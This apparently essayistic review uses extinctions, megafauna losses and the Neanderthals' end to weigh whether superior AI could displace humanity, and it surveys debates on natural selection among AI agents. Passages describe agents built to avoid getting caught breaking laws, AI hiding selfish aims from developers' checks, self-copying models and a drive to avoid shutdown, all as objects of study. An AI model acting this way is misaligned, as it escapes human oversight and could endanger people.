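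Living carnivores show that severe competition does not always end in extinction. *Macroecological Evidence for Competitive Regional-Scale Interactions between the Two Major Clades of Mammal Carnivores* reports signs that cat-like and dog-like carnivores affect each other's diversity today. In some species, other carnivores cause up to 68 percent of deaths. Tigers, leopards and dholes (Asian wild dogs) eat much of the same prey, but all three still exist. Humans have made all three rarer, though competition for deer was not the main cause.

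### Bacteria and the resources they kept

Animals and bacteria differ more in complexity than cats and dogs do, yet bacteria have survived very well alongside animals. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article in Scientific American, uses bacteria as a hopeful precedent for people. For most of the Earth's history, life consisted mainly of single-celled organisms. When plants and animals evolved, they created new ways of living without eliminating all the old ones. Some bacteria carried on much as before, while others moved into new habitats, such as the guts of animals.

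In the model, bacteria that live deep in mud have an α12 close to zero, because animals use almost nothing that these bacteria need. For gut bacteria the coefficient is negative, since each additional animal provides more habitat. The article expresses hope for a similar relationship between people and intelligent machines. People need oxygen and organic food, which machines don't need, and machines might be willing to get their materials and energy from elsewhere in the solar system.

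The obvious reply is that bacteria kept resources that animals could not take. No animal can live on the chemicals that feed bacteria in airless mud, and no animal could clear bacteria out of the soil or the sea. Doing so would also harm animals, which depend on bacteria to recycle nutrients and often to digest food. Bacteria are also an enormous collection of species, so they could survive as a group even if a great many of those species died out, just as animals rose as a group even though many early animals left no descendants.

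People have no such reserve. A machine has no use for bread, but it could generate electricity with the land and sunlight that wheat needs. The overlap might be small for each machine. Under the condition α12 < K1/K2, though, if the world could support twice as many machines, people could survive only half as much overlap with each one.

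## Extinctions caused by humans, and the end of the Neanderthals

The last 50,000 years provide better examples for premise 3 than the cats, clams and turtles of the last section, which, as far as anyone knows, did not win by being cleverer than their rivals. During this period, *Homo sapiens*, an unusually intelligent newcomer, spread across the world, and most of the largest land animals died out. The Neanderthals, among the closest relatives of modern humans, also disappeared.

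In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, kpurens applies these cases to AI. The post argues that humans caused extinctions on every continent they settled, and that the losses came suddenly, soon after people arrived. Most of the species lost were large mammals, which competed with people directly or indirectly. The post ends with two hopeful exceptions: Africa, where large animals evolved alongside humans and mostly survived, and dogs, which became people's partners. A commenter adds that humans outcompeted every other species of upright, large-brained ape, and expects people to go extinct, as *Homo habilis* did, if advanced AI becomes "ecologically competitive with us".

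### Which large mammals died, and when

*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) counted 177 mammal species weighing at least 10 kilograms that disappeared from a continent or the whole world between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The table gives the paper's counts, with dates from *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review by Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024). Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line.

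| Region | Species lost | Main period of losses (years ago) | Hominins before *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australasia | 26 | 60,000–40,000 | None |
| North America | 43 | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 | None |
| South America | 62 | As in North America | None |
| Europe | 19 | 60,000–5,000, varying by region | Yes |
| Asia | 38 | As in Europe | Yes, in most of the continent |
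| Africa | 18 | Many losses came earlier | Yes, for longest |

The rows add up to more than 177 because some species disappeared from more than one continent. The biggest animals fared worst. Of 57 species of plant-eaters that weighed a ton or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000, including the elephants and most of the rhinoceroses. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023) reconstructs past numbers from the genomes of 139 surviving species and finds that 91 percent of them declined, although we might have expected them to multiply once their rivals were gone.

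Large animals are vulnerable to hunting because they breed slowly. If hunters kill 3 percent of a population each year, rabbits easily make up the loss, but a species that can grow by at most 2 percent a year shrinks by about 1 percent. At that rate, a hunter would see the herds decline by only a third over 40 years, but a population of a million would fall to one animal in about 1,400 years.

### Humans or the climate

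Svenning and colleagues find little support for climate as a major cause of the extinctions, although the climate also changed sharply during these millennia as the last ice age reached its coldest point and then ended. Large animals had survived several earlier ice ages that were at least as severe. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they vanished from both. Few plants and small animals went extinct, though a harsh climate should have harmed them too.

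Geography supports the same conclusion. In regions without earlier hominins, the well-dated extinctions happened around or after the time people arrived. Woolly mammoths survived in the far north thousands of years into the present warm period. Thylacines (marsupial predators also called Tasmanian tigers) and Tasmanian devils disappeared from mainland Australia at about the time people introduced dingoes, but both survived in Tasmania. If a newcomer displaces an older group, the older group should survive where the newcomer never arrived. The South American fossils showed no pattern this clear.

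Sandom and colleagues quantified this pattern by grouping countries according to whether hominins originated there, earlier hominins arrived before *Homo sapiens*, or *Homo sapiens* arrived first. This grouping explained 64 percent of the variation in the share of species each country lost, whereas the best combination of climate measures explained 20 percent. In their combined analysis, climate had a visible effect only in Europe and Asia. The 64 percent figure is impressive for such a crude measure, but the three groups largely follow the continents, so other differences between continents could inflate it. The study is also not fully independent of the 2024 review, since Jens-Christian Svenning worked on both.

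Researchers still disagree about how far humans and climate each contributed to these extinctions. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, cites two recent modeling studies that reached opposite conclusions, and notes that archaeological sites with the remains of these animals are rare. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (2026), a review of past climate crises, describes an extensive debate, including the possibility that environmental change may have made species more vulnerable. Hunters could then have killed off populations that the climate had already reduced. Even so, the extinctions would have depended on humans if the animals could otherwise have recovered, as they had after earlier ice ages.

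Australia is the hardest case. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* (2016) finds from 659 fossil dates that the losses did not follow changes in aridity. But Australia has no known site where people killed these animals. According to *Australia's First Peoples* (2025), a cut in an extinct kangaroo's leg bone, once taken as evidence of butchery, was probably made after the bone had dried out or fossilized, perhaps by someone collecting it. *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* (2025) notes that a handful of securely identified and dated fossils could shift the debate in either direction.

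The evidence that humans were responsible is therefore much stronger for the worldwide pattern than for every individual place. It is not well established that the extinctions were as sudden as kpurens describes. According to the Australian dates, the large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived, or more than 500 human generations later. In South America, sites where people killed large animals span about 10,000 years. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (2025) reports hunters on the island more than 4,000 years ago, but large-animal populations in its wetter regions collapsed only about 1,000 years ago. New Zealand's giant flightless birds disappeared much faster, perhaps within a century or two of settlement, but that is still slow compared with a takeoff of a few months.

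People did not need to want a species gone to cause its extinction, which was a by-product of hunting for food, burning vegetation and clearing land. Chimpanzees have nearly died out in several countries in the same way. Most of the victims were prey, and people took little of the mammoths' grass, so the extinctions of large plant-eaters mostly do not support premise 3. Machines would not hunt people for food, so land clearance is a closer precedent than mammoth hunting for how machines might cause human extinction.

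### Predators that lost their food

Carnivores fit the premise better, because hominins wanted the same meat. In *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) analyzed 279 fossil finds of 88 carnivore species from the last four million years. Over roughly that period, hominin brains grew from less than 500 cubic centimeters to around 1,500. The extinction rate of carnivores heavier than 21 kilograms rose with brain size, while the rate for smaller carnivores stayed the same. Changes in temperature and rainfall did not explain the difference.

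The researchers suggest that early hominins drove predators off their kills, perhaps with thorny branches, long before they hunted large animals. A lion, which makes a few large kills, loses much more food to each theft than a small carnivore that eats many mice quickly and leaves little to steal.

Brain size and extinction both rose over the four million years, so this could be one of Yule's nonsense-correlations. The team partly addressed this by including models in which the extinction rate shifted at some point without a specified cause, and brain size fitted the fossils better. Shrinking forests fitted about as well as brain size, however, because forest cover and brain size changed together. To separate the two, the team looked at North America. Forests shrank worldwide, but the share of large species among North American carnivores rose slightly, from 34–37 percent to 42–43 percent.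 This weakens the forest explanation but does not prove that theft caused the extinctions.

If Faurby and colleagues are right, East Africa is the closest match in the fossil record to premise 3. Even there, the losses took millions of years, and 9 of the 88 species still live in the region.

### Why Africa kept more of its large animals

Sub-Saharan African countries lost no more than 13 percent of their large mammals in the period Sandom and colleagues studied, whereas Uruguay lost 78 percent. The explanation kpurens favors is shared evolution. African animals lived with hominins for millions of years while hominin hunting slowly improved, so they could adapt at each stage. Animals in Australia and the Americas had no such chance to adapt before they met skilled hunters. How the African animals adapted is unclear, though Svenning and colleagues point out that heavily hunted animals today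 become smaller and reproduce more.

A second explanation is that Africa had already lost its most vulnerable species, so its animals look resilient because the count begins after the worst losses. *Disruption of trait-environment relationships in African megafauna occurred in the middle Pleistocene* (2023) describes losses at several points since the early Pliocene, about five million years ago. Giant tortoises, which are easy to catch, disappeared from Africa before they did elsewhere.

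Disease could also have protected them. Parasites that had evolved with hominins may have kept human numbers lower in Africa than in places people had only just reached. Climate is a weaker explanation. African temperatures changed little, but rainfall changed a great deal, particularly in West Africa, where extinctions were exceptionally rare. South America had similar climate changes and far more extinctions.

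The three better explanations have quite different implications for people:

- Shared evolution is encouraging only if machines improve slowly. People can adapt by learning as well as by breeding, so a takeoff over several decades might give them enough time. A takeoff of six months would be over before schools, courts or parliaments had changed much.
- Earlier losses are no comfort at all, since humanity, as a single species, would have to survive the first encounter.
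- Disease suggests that a weaker party can survive if something keeps the stronger one's numbers down. For machines this could be a shortage of chips or a legal limit. In the competition model of the last section, either would keep K2 low.

### The species that gained

Some species benefited from human expansion. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out, but there are more than a billion cattle today. One or both species of domestic camel also outlived their wild forms. Dogs, which descend from wolves, live almost everywhere people do.

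Cattle depend on their keepers' demand for meat, milk and labor, as horses did before tractors. People who survived by working for machines would likewise be safe only as long as the machines needed the work. Dogs are a slightly better precedent, since many owners keep them for company and would not replace them with something more efficient. Even so, the partnership that kpurens hopes for depends on the stronger side still wanting it.

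Other species gained without any partnership. Cardini describes how bison spread in North America after mammoths and horses had disappeared. In Europe, bison numbers have risen more than 160-fold since the 1960s, and wolf numbers have risen at least about 19-fold. Svenning and colleagues attribute the recovery of Europe's large animals to greater tolerance. People did not become less intelligent in those decades, and wolves did not become better at resisting them. Cardini argues that human destructiveness is not fixed, because culture can change quickly. The harm an abler species does depends partly on what it values, but a change in values can help a weaker species only if it survives until the change happens.

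### How the Neanderthals disappeared

The commenter on kpurens's post counts *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis* among the species that "we" defeated. All three had vanished long before *Homo sapiens* appeared, *Ardipithecus* about four million years earlier. Earlier hominins may have displaced some of them, but a few may have been human ancestors, which would make their disappearance pseudoextinction. The Neanderthals are a better example because modern humans certainly met them.

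Neanderthals arose in Eurasia about 400,000 years ago. According to *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025), modern humans had spread through Eurasia by around 45,000 years ago, and Neanderthals probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. These dates give an overlap of 4,000 to 6,000 years. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* places some of the last groups in southern Spain about 37,000 years ago, which would make the overlap longer. Neanderthals and modern humans seem to have coexisted for far longer in the Middle East.

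#### Competition

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined the locations and dates of archaeological sites with simulations of the ancient climate to estimate the conditions in which Neanderthals and modern humans lived during cold and mild phases. They found that the two groups used similar niches, which is when competition should be most severe. Other supporters of the competition explanation credit modern humans with better technology, a broader diet and larger social networks.

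Over such a long overlap, even a small advantage could have been enough. If modern humans out-reproduced Neanderthals by 2 percent per generation in a habitat that could support only a fixed number of people, they would go from equal numbers to outnumbering Neanderthals by about 52 to 1 in 200 generations, or 5,000 years. The advantage could also have been something other than intelligence, since the two species may have been similarly intelligent. Neanderthals made sophisticated tools, buried their dead and may have made art, and some prehistorians dispute that the first modern humans in Europe were more capable.

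#### Small numbers and inbreeding

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, asked whether Neanderthals could have died out without any rival. They built two models of small populations, which face three dangers: inbreeding, difficulty finding partners or helpers (an Allee effect), and runs of bad luck that can remove the last few families. The models suggest that these dangers might have been enough to cause the extinction, even if Neanderthals had the same mental and social abilities as modern humans.

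The result depends on how many Neanderthals there were, which is very uncertain. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025), a study that simulates the change from Neanderthals to modern humans in Spain and Portugal, cites one estimate of 5,000 to 70,000 across their whole range and derives another of 75,000 to 150,000. If 5 percent of them lived in Iberia, the population there was between 250 and 7,500. In the simulation, a large Neanderthal population with a high birth rate and advanced culture would have survived unless something caused a sudden collapse. The researchers doubt that such a population existed because it does not fit the archaeological evidence.

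Bones and DNA from some places suggest inbreeding. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (2019) interprets unusual bones from one Spanish cave as a sign of it, and Neanderthals in the Altai Mountains of Siberia lived in small, isolated groups. But geneticists have now studied 27 individuals from Belgium and France who lived shortly before Neanderthals died out. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) reports almost no mating between close relatives in this group, even between first cousins. One of the geneticists, Benjamin Peter, said that this population "does not seem to be dying out".

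*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026) also tests whether harmful mutations were building up, as they have in some species close to extinction. Three measures, including the ratio of mutations that alter a protein to those that do not, show no significant difference between early and late Neanderthals. Both samples are small, so the comparison could have missed a modest increase, but it shows no sign of a genetic collapse in this region.

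#### Climate

Another 2026 study is bleaker. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* traces most late European Neanderthals to one expansion from southwestern France about 65,000 years ago. The researchers used mitochondrial DNA, a small part of the genome inherited only from the mother. They compared 10 new sequences with 49 older ones, according to Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'*. The senior author, Cosimo Posth, thinks ice destroyed the northern groups and one southern group survived and repopulated the continent. The Insider's Russian account of the study, *Почти все поздние неандертальцы были потомками одной небольшой группы*, adds that the effective population fell again from about 45,000 years ago and reached its lowest point 3,000 years later. The effective population is the number of breeding individuals that would explain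 the observed genetic diversity, and is usually well below the number alive.

A population can have low genetic diversity without inbreeding. For example, all the families in a region can share a distant ancestor even if nobody marries a cousin. Posth thinks low diversity made Neanderthals less able to withstand changes in climate and other disruptions, but he does not believe their extinction had a single cause.

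Climate alone does not easily explain the Neanderthals' extinction, because they had survived earlier ice ages. Anthropology & Primatology's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) reports that in simulations of Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago, climate rarely wiped out the Neanderthals unless the incoming population of modern humans grew large. This suggests that the newcomers made the difference, but it does not show how. They could have taken food, spread disease or married into Neanderthal groups.

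#### Chance

*Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans* (2012) assumes that Neanderthals and modern humans were equally fit. In its model, two groups in the Middle East occasionally exchange members, and family lines continue or die out by chance. In a basic model of this kind, with a constant total population, the probability that a group's lines eventually take over equals the group's starting share. Neanderthals who made up 10 percent of the total would have disappeared nine times out of ten, with no disadvantage except their smaller number. Their odds would have been worse if migrants from Africa could also replace modern humans' losses.

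#### Absorption

The 2025 model of genetic dilution involves repeated arrivals of small groups of modern humans who interbreed with Neanderthals. Suppose that in every generation newcomers contribute a fraction m of the parents in a Neanderthal population. After t generations, the remaining Neanderthal share of the ancestry is

(1 − m)^t

If 1 percent of Neanderthals were absorbed each generation, 13 percent would remain after 200 generations, compared with only 1 percent if the rate were 2.3 percent. Either absorption at the higher rate or a 2 percent reproductive advantage for modern humans would nearly remove the Neanderthals in about 5,000 years, so we cannot distinguish between the two from the length of the overlap.

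If modern humans were gradually joining Neanderthal groups, late Neanderthals should carry their DNA. Playtech's *Nu erau condamnați genetic* reports that the individuals from Belgium and France show no recent gene flow from modern humans, although modern humans were already in Europe. That counts against the idea that incoming modern humans diluted the Neanderthal population in this region. Neanderthals could still have joined modern human groups, since this would have left no trace in the DNA of those who stayed behind.

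### Extinction, absorption or both

Some Neanderthals certainly had children with modern humans. In 2004, *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* concluded from simulations that interbreeding had been absent or extremely rare in Europe, and that Neanderthals and modern humans were probably separate species. A few years later, geneticists found Neanderthal DNA in living people. The 2012 model uses an early estimate that 1 to 4 percent of the DNA of people outside Africa is Neanderthal, about the share a person would inherit from one ancestor five or six generations back.

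Infrequent contact could explain a small share of Neanderthal DNA. The 2012 model is most likely to reproduce that share if the two groups exchanged one pair of individuals about every 77 generations, though its average estimate is one pair every 12 generations. Both rates come from a simplified model of the Middle East and do not measure how often the groups met in Europe.

Neanderthals have living descendants, so they did not go extinct in the strict sense. But no Neanderthal population remains, and most of their family lines seem to have ended without mixing with other humans. The best answer is that Neanderthals were partly absorbed but mostly died out. The genomes from Belgium and France weaken the case that they simply blended in, at least there, and make it more plausible that whole groups died out beside neighbors with whom they had few or no children.

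For people facing machines, the cause of the Neanderthals' end matters more than what it is called. Competition would support premise 3, though perhaps only by showing what a slight advantage can do over thousands of years. If small numbers were decisive, the precedent hardly applies to more than eight billion people, unless another disaster had already killed most of them. If chance was decisive, the danger is different, because the side that can replenish its numbers wins even if it is no better. Absorption was possible only because Neanderthals and modern humans were similar enough to have children together. People could not join a population of machines that way. They would have to find a technical means, and the result might or might not still count as human.

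## Whether the comparison carries over from species to machines

People compare humanity's future with the fossil record in two ways. Some argue that humanity will probably die out because about 99 percent of the species that ever lived have done so. Others, like Moravec, cite a mechanism, in which a better competitor takes the resources that an older species lives on. The base rate has almost no bearing on what would happen in a takeoff, although it sounds more alarming than the mechanism.

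### Why the 99 percent figure proves little

The figure adds up losses over hundreds of millions of years. Suppose that an average species lasts a million years, a common rough estimate for mammals, and that the number of species alive stays the same. In 500 million years, the whole stock of species would turn over about 500 times. Only one in 500 of all the species that ever existed would still be alive, so 99.8 percent would be gone, even though each of them had been very safe in any particular century. The risk per century is roughly

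100 years / 1,000,000 years = 1/10,000

If the average species lasts one million years, its risk of extinction is about one in 10,000 per century, or one in two million during a six-month takeoff. If the average is ten million years, both risks are ten times smaller. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. At a constant risk of one in 10,000 per century, about three in four species would last that long, so our survival so far is not unusual.

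Someone who thinks that superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity this century is therefore claiming a risk a thousand times the base rate. That could be correct, just as a passenger on a sinking ship is far more likely to drown than the average person, but it would need evidence specific to superintelligence. A more relevant base rate would be how often, and how quickly, species died out after meeting a much abler competitor. Palaeontologists have no such figure, partly because they often cannot establish that two groups competed at all, as with the sparassodonts and the northern cats.

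### Hanson and Yudkowsky on comparisons with the past

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about when a comparison with the past is evidence about AI. In a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson argued that a comparison is useful if it picks out the features that matter for the question. How hard a hammer hits, for example, depends on the length of its handle and the weight of its head, not on its color. He thought that studies of innovation and economic growth had identified such features for AI, and that in these respects the arrival of machine minds resembles earlier transitions such as the beginnings of farming and industry.

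Replying in "Whence Your Abstractions?", Yudkowsky doubted that features chosen to fit past events would still be the right ones for something new. Someone who understood atoms could in principle have predicted the origin of life without any earlier event of the same kind to compare it with, because atoms behave the same way inside a cell as outside it. He wanted to predict AI the same way, from the causes at work inside it.

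Hanson's approach needs general knowledge that still holds in the new case, and Yudkowsky's needs a detailed understanding of machines that do not exist yet, so each could fairly accuse the other of overconfidence. Moravec's comparison with marsupials does badly by either standard, since the only clear similarity between their situation and ours is the arrival of a newcomer described as superior. The theory of competition does better because it specifies the relevant conditions: the newcomers must multiply, need the same resources as the older species, and take them without regard for that species. Machines could meet these conditions regardless of what killed the sparassodonts.

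### Selection among AI systems

A newcomer can displace others without having evolved to do so, as farmers did when they cleared the chimpanzees' forests. Evolution still matters here because, if natural selection acts on machines, it might make them disregard people even though their makers wanted the opposite.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the most detailed argument for this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will differ because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. Later agents will resemble earlier ones because developers copy, customize and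 imitate existing systems, and reuse designs and data even when they train a new one from scratch. He expects the agents that are more useful, or merely appear to be, to spread.

Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He imagines one company that tells its agent not to break the law, and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options and will generally do better, so others adopt agents like it. It is therefore not enough for some developers to build considerate systems, because less considerate systems will outcompete them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also argues that AIs "will simply be more fit than humans".

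Selection could change AI agents faster than humans because their generations could be much shorter. Suppose that one agent in a hundred is willing to break the law when nobody is looking, and that companies copy such agents 5 percent more often than the rest in every generation. After about 94 generations, these agents would make up half the population. That would take more than 2,300 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than two years if companies replaced their agents every week.

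Researchers have begun to look for these conditions in existing AI. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each finished model as an organism and its fine-tuned versions and successors as offspring. Adjustments during a single training run correspond to an organism's development, so they do not count as selection. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model reproduced itself with heritable variation, and selection made it better at copying itself. However, the copies depended on their environment to run and train them, much as a virus depends on a cell. Most mutations were lethal, and any lineage that copied itself perfectly stopped evolving.

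Hendrycks's argument fits a slow takeoff better than a fast one. He expects many different systems to spread and improve gradually, and thinks a single system is unlikely to get far ahead almost overnight. If one did, selection would have no population of rivals to act on.

### Breeding and running wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions also hold when people do the selecting, and dog breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test AI is domesticated, since companies decide which models to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of defining natural selection so broadly that it includes breeding, then drawing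 conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, companies still copy the law-breaking agents 5 percent more often, but inspectors find and withdraw 10 percent of them in each generation. The number of law-breaking agents relative to the others then changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 per generation. After 94 generations, only about one agent in 20,000 is a law-breaker. Lewontin's three conditions are met with or without the inspections, but law-breaking agents become more common without them and rarer with them.

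But if the inspectors catch only 3 percent, the law-breakers still take over, in about 250 generations instead of 94. So the disagreement is partly about how good the inspectors are. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels take the pessimistic side. In the abstract of their paper in The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control the reproduction of AI, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry replied that they had overstated how close the dangerous kind of evolution is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong. As systems become more complex, they write, people can judge them only by their behavior, and such tests easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves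 without explicit instructions to do so.

A clever system might also work out what its developers are checking for and hide it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfish machines, but training might still produce some selfishness by accident, and deception would then keep developers from finding and removing it. Boudry and Friederich grant that deceptive AI could be catastrophic, but they would not call such a catastrophe Darwinian.

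The two sides agree about what would happen if AI "went feral", reproducing without human supervision while its copies competed for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich think this could gravely endanger human societies. According to their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be central, absolute and complete. Regulators would still need to know when a system had come too close to independence. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that the distinction between breeding and open ecosystems will be hard to apply until somebody turns it into measurable limits.

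A superintelligence might not be shaped by either breeding or natural selection. Boudry and Friederich ask why a system far cleverer than people would leave its development to a process as clumsy as natural selection when it could redesign itself according to a plan. If they are right, the Darwinian reason to expect selfishness weakens as machines become more capable. But what happened to people would then depend on the machine's goals.

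### Shared needs and indifference

The theory of competition also requires that machines and people need the same resources, and both do need land, energy and metals. The share machines use today is a poor guide to their future share if it grows quickly. If machines used a thousandth of the world's land and that share doubled every year, they would use all of it in ten years. But they would have to build power stations and factories at that pace. A superintelligence that arose through better software on existing computers would at first take nothing from farmers.

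It would also need a reason to take it. Writers on AI risk appeal both to natural selection and to instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so almost any capable machine would try to do both. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which quotes that line, Boudry objects that the argument relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. He takes natural selection more seriously, because it is proven to produce selfish creatures and works in computers as well as in living things.

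Russell is right that a machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, but that is far from a reason to clear the wheat fields. The machine would clear them only if the extra land were worth the trouble of taking and its goals gave little or no weight to the people living there. Indifference would then be enough for it to take the land, as it was in the chimpanzees' case.

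### Goals, foresight and law

The most important difference between the two cases is that engineers try to design the aims of AI systems, whereas nobody designed the aims of the northern cats. If the engineers succeed, a machine's superior ability is no threat, because the machine will use it on people's behalf.

A population's attempts to adapt may fail, and greater ability to search for better behavior can then make the failure worse. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population that searches for better behavior and keeps whatever an evaluator scores highest. In the simplest version, each individual chooses one of two actions, and only one action succeeds in any generation. Suppose action A succeeds in 80 percent of generations and action B in the other 20 percent. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of its members choose A, since a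 population that always chose A would die out the first time B was needed. But suppose the evaluator scores behavior as if the two actions were equally likely to succeed. More searching then brings the population to an even split sooner. Its score improves as it approaches that split, even though a evenly split population typically grows about 18 percent less per generation than it could.

In the model, real-world results can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. A fast takeoff might not leave enough time for that. The model shows that a more powerful search does not fix a wrongly chosen target, but it does not show how often engineers will choose the wrong one.

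Engineers, unlike marsupials, can also foresee dangers. Boudry and Friederich point to civil aviation and nuclear power, which became much safer even though companies and countries competed to provide them. Passengers avoided airlines they thought unsafe, and regulators imposed standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

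Competition helped passengers because they were both the customers and the likely victims. A company has no such reason to switch suppliers if the AI system it buys serves it well and harms everyone else. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention two more differences. Engineers understand how a reactor fails and can guard against a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI could fail in countless ways. Engineers also understand much less of what happens inside the AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers bred plants for thousands of years without knowing anything about DNA, though they admit that some of the potatoes bred this way were poisonous.

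Foresight helps only if people act on it. Müller and colleagues use the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning, arguing that scientists already knew the routes by which a new virus could pass from animals to humans and that stricter rules could have restricted them. They conclude that regulators should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, without waiting for certainty. Their argument is a reason for precautions but not evidence that the worst outcome is likely.

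People can also make laws and bargains. Animals cooperate, but litopterns could not bargain with the cats that hunted them or enforce an agreement. Laws might protect people in an AI economy as they protect pensioners today, but whoever obeyed those laws could lose out to competitors who did not.

### Two states run by AI

The November 2023 Scientific American article that offered bacteria as a hopeful precedent also makes a darker argument. It describes two imaginary countries run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country devotes itself to satisfying its people's every wish. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it becomes more powerful. It might take over the first country and eventually decide to do without its own people. The same could happen between companies. Neither AI has to dislike people for this to happen,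 because competition removes the one that cares more about them.

How fast this would happen depends on how fast the economies grow. Suppose the two countries start out equal, and each could double its economy every year by reinvesting all its output. The generous one spends 20 percent of its output on its people, and the mean one spends 2 percent. After ten years, the mean country's economy is 2.6 times as large as its neighbor's, and after 50 years it is more than 100 times as large. If full reinvestment produced growth of only 10 percent a year, it would be 2.3 times as large after 50 years. Generosity is therefore much more dangerous in a fast-growing economy, as long as people receive a constant share of output.

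If people accept a constant amount instead, the danger almost disappears. Suppose that in the fast-growing case, each country keeps spending what it spent on its people in the first year. Ten years later, that spending is a negligible part of either economy, and the less generous country never gets even a quarter larger than the generous one. A small lead could still decide a war, and people might not be content with a fixed income while the economy doubled every year. But the argument does not show that competition must make care for people unaffordable. Hendrycks adds that global coordination could prevent competitive struggles, though he calls the required degree of coordination unprecedented.

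The article advises people to keep a role in the economy, which would be hard if a superintelligence did nearly all intellectual work better and more cheaply. It also warns that some owners of AI-run organizations will want to dominate, even if the machines do not. This warning applies sooner, because many early AI-run organizations will probably have human owners.

### Evolution without a ladder

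Both Moravec's rule and premise 3 rank competitors by ability. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, rejected such rankings in a 2017 essay. He argued that a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person, because every species alive today descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that reproduced successfully for about three billion years. He also thought intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, because it consists of many separate abilities. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He therefore expected AI to produce hundreds of new kinds of mind that differ from human minds rather than simply surpassing them.

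Kelly is right that evolution is not a ladder, and biology does not support the idea that machines must replace people because they are the next step up. But to displace people, machines would need only an advantage in the abilities that decide who gets the land and the energy. Kelly also wrote that he could find no evidence of exponential growth in the performance of AI. METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete have since provided some, though they do not measure intelligence as a whole.

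In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), David Klotz of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart uses the fossil record to question whether intelligence helps species survive. He notes that horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. Brains do not seem to have helped animals survive mass extinctions. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or in water. Mammals' brains grew larger afterwards, when the extinction of the dinosaurs had left room for mammals. Today, mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters.

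Klotz also describes an "existential risk paradox". As far as he knows, general intelligence is the only survival strategy that endangers the species that uses it. Humans needed roughly 290,000 years to invent farming and only about 10,000 more to invent nuclear weapons. He thinks even an AI with good aims could inherit this problem, because any mind able to change the world on a large scale can do so in ways it did not predict.

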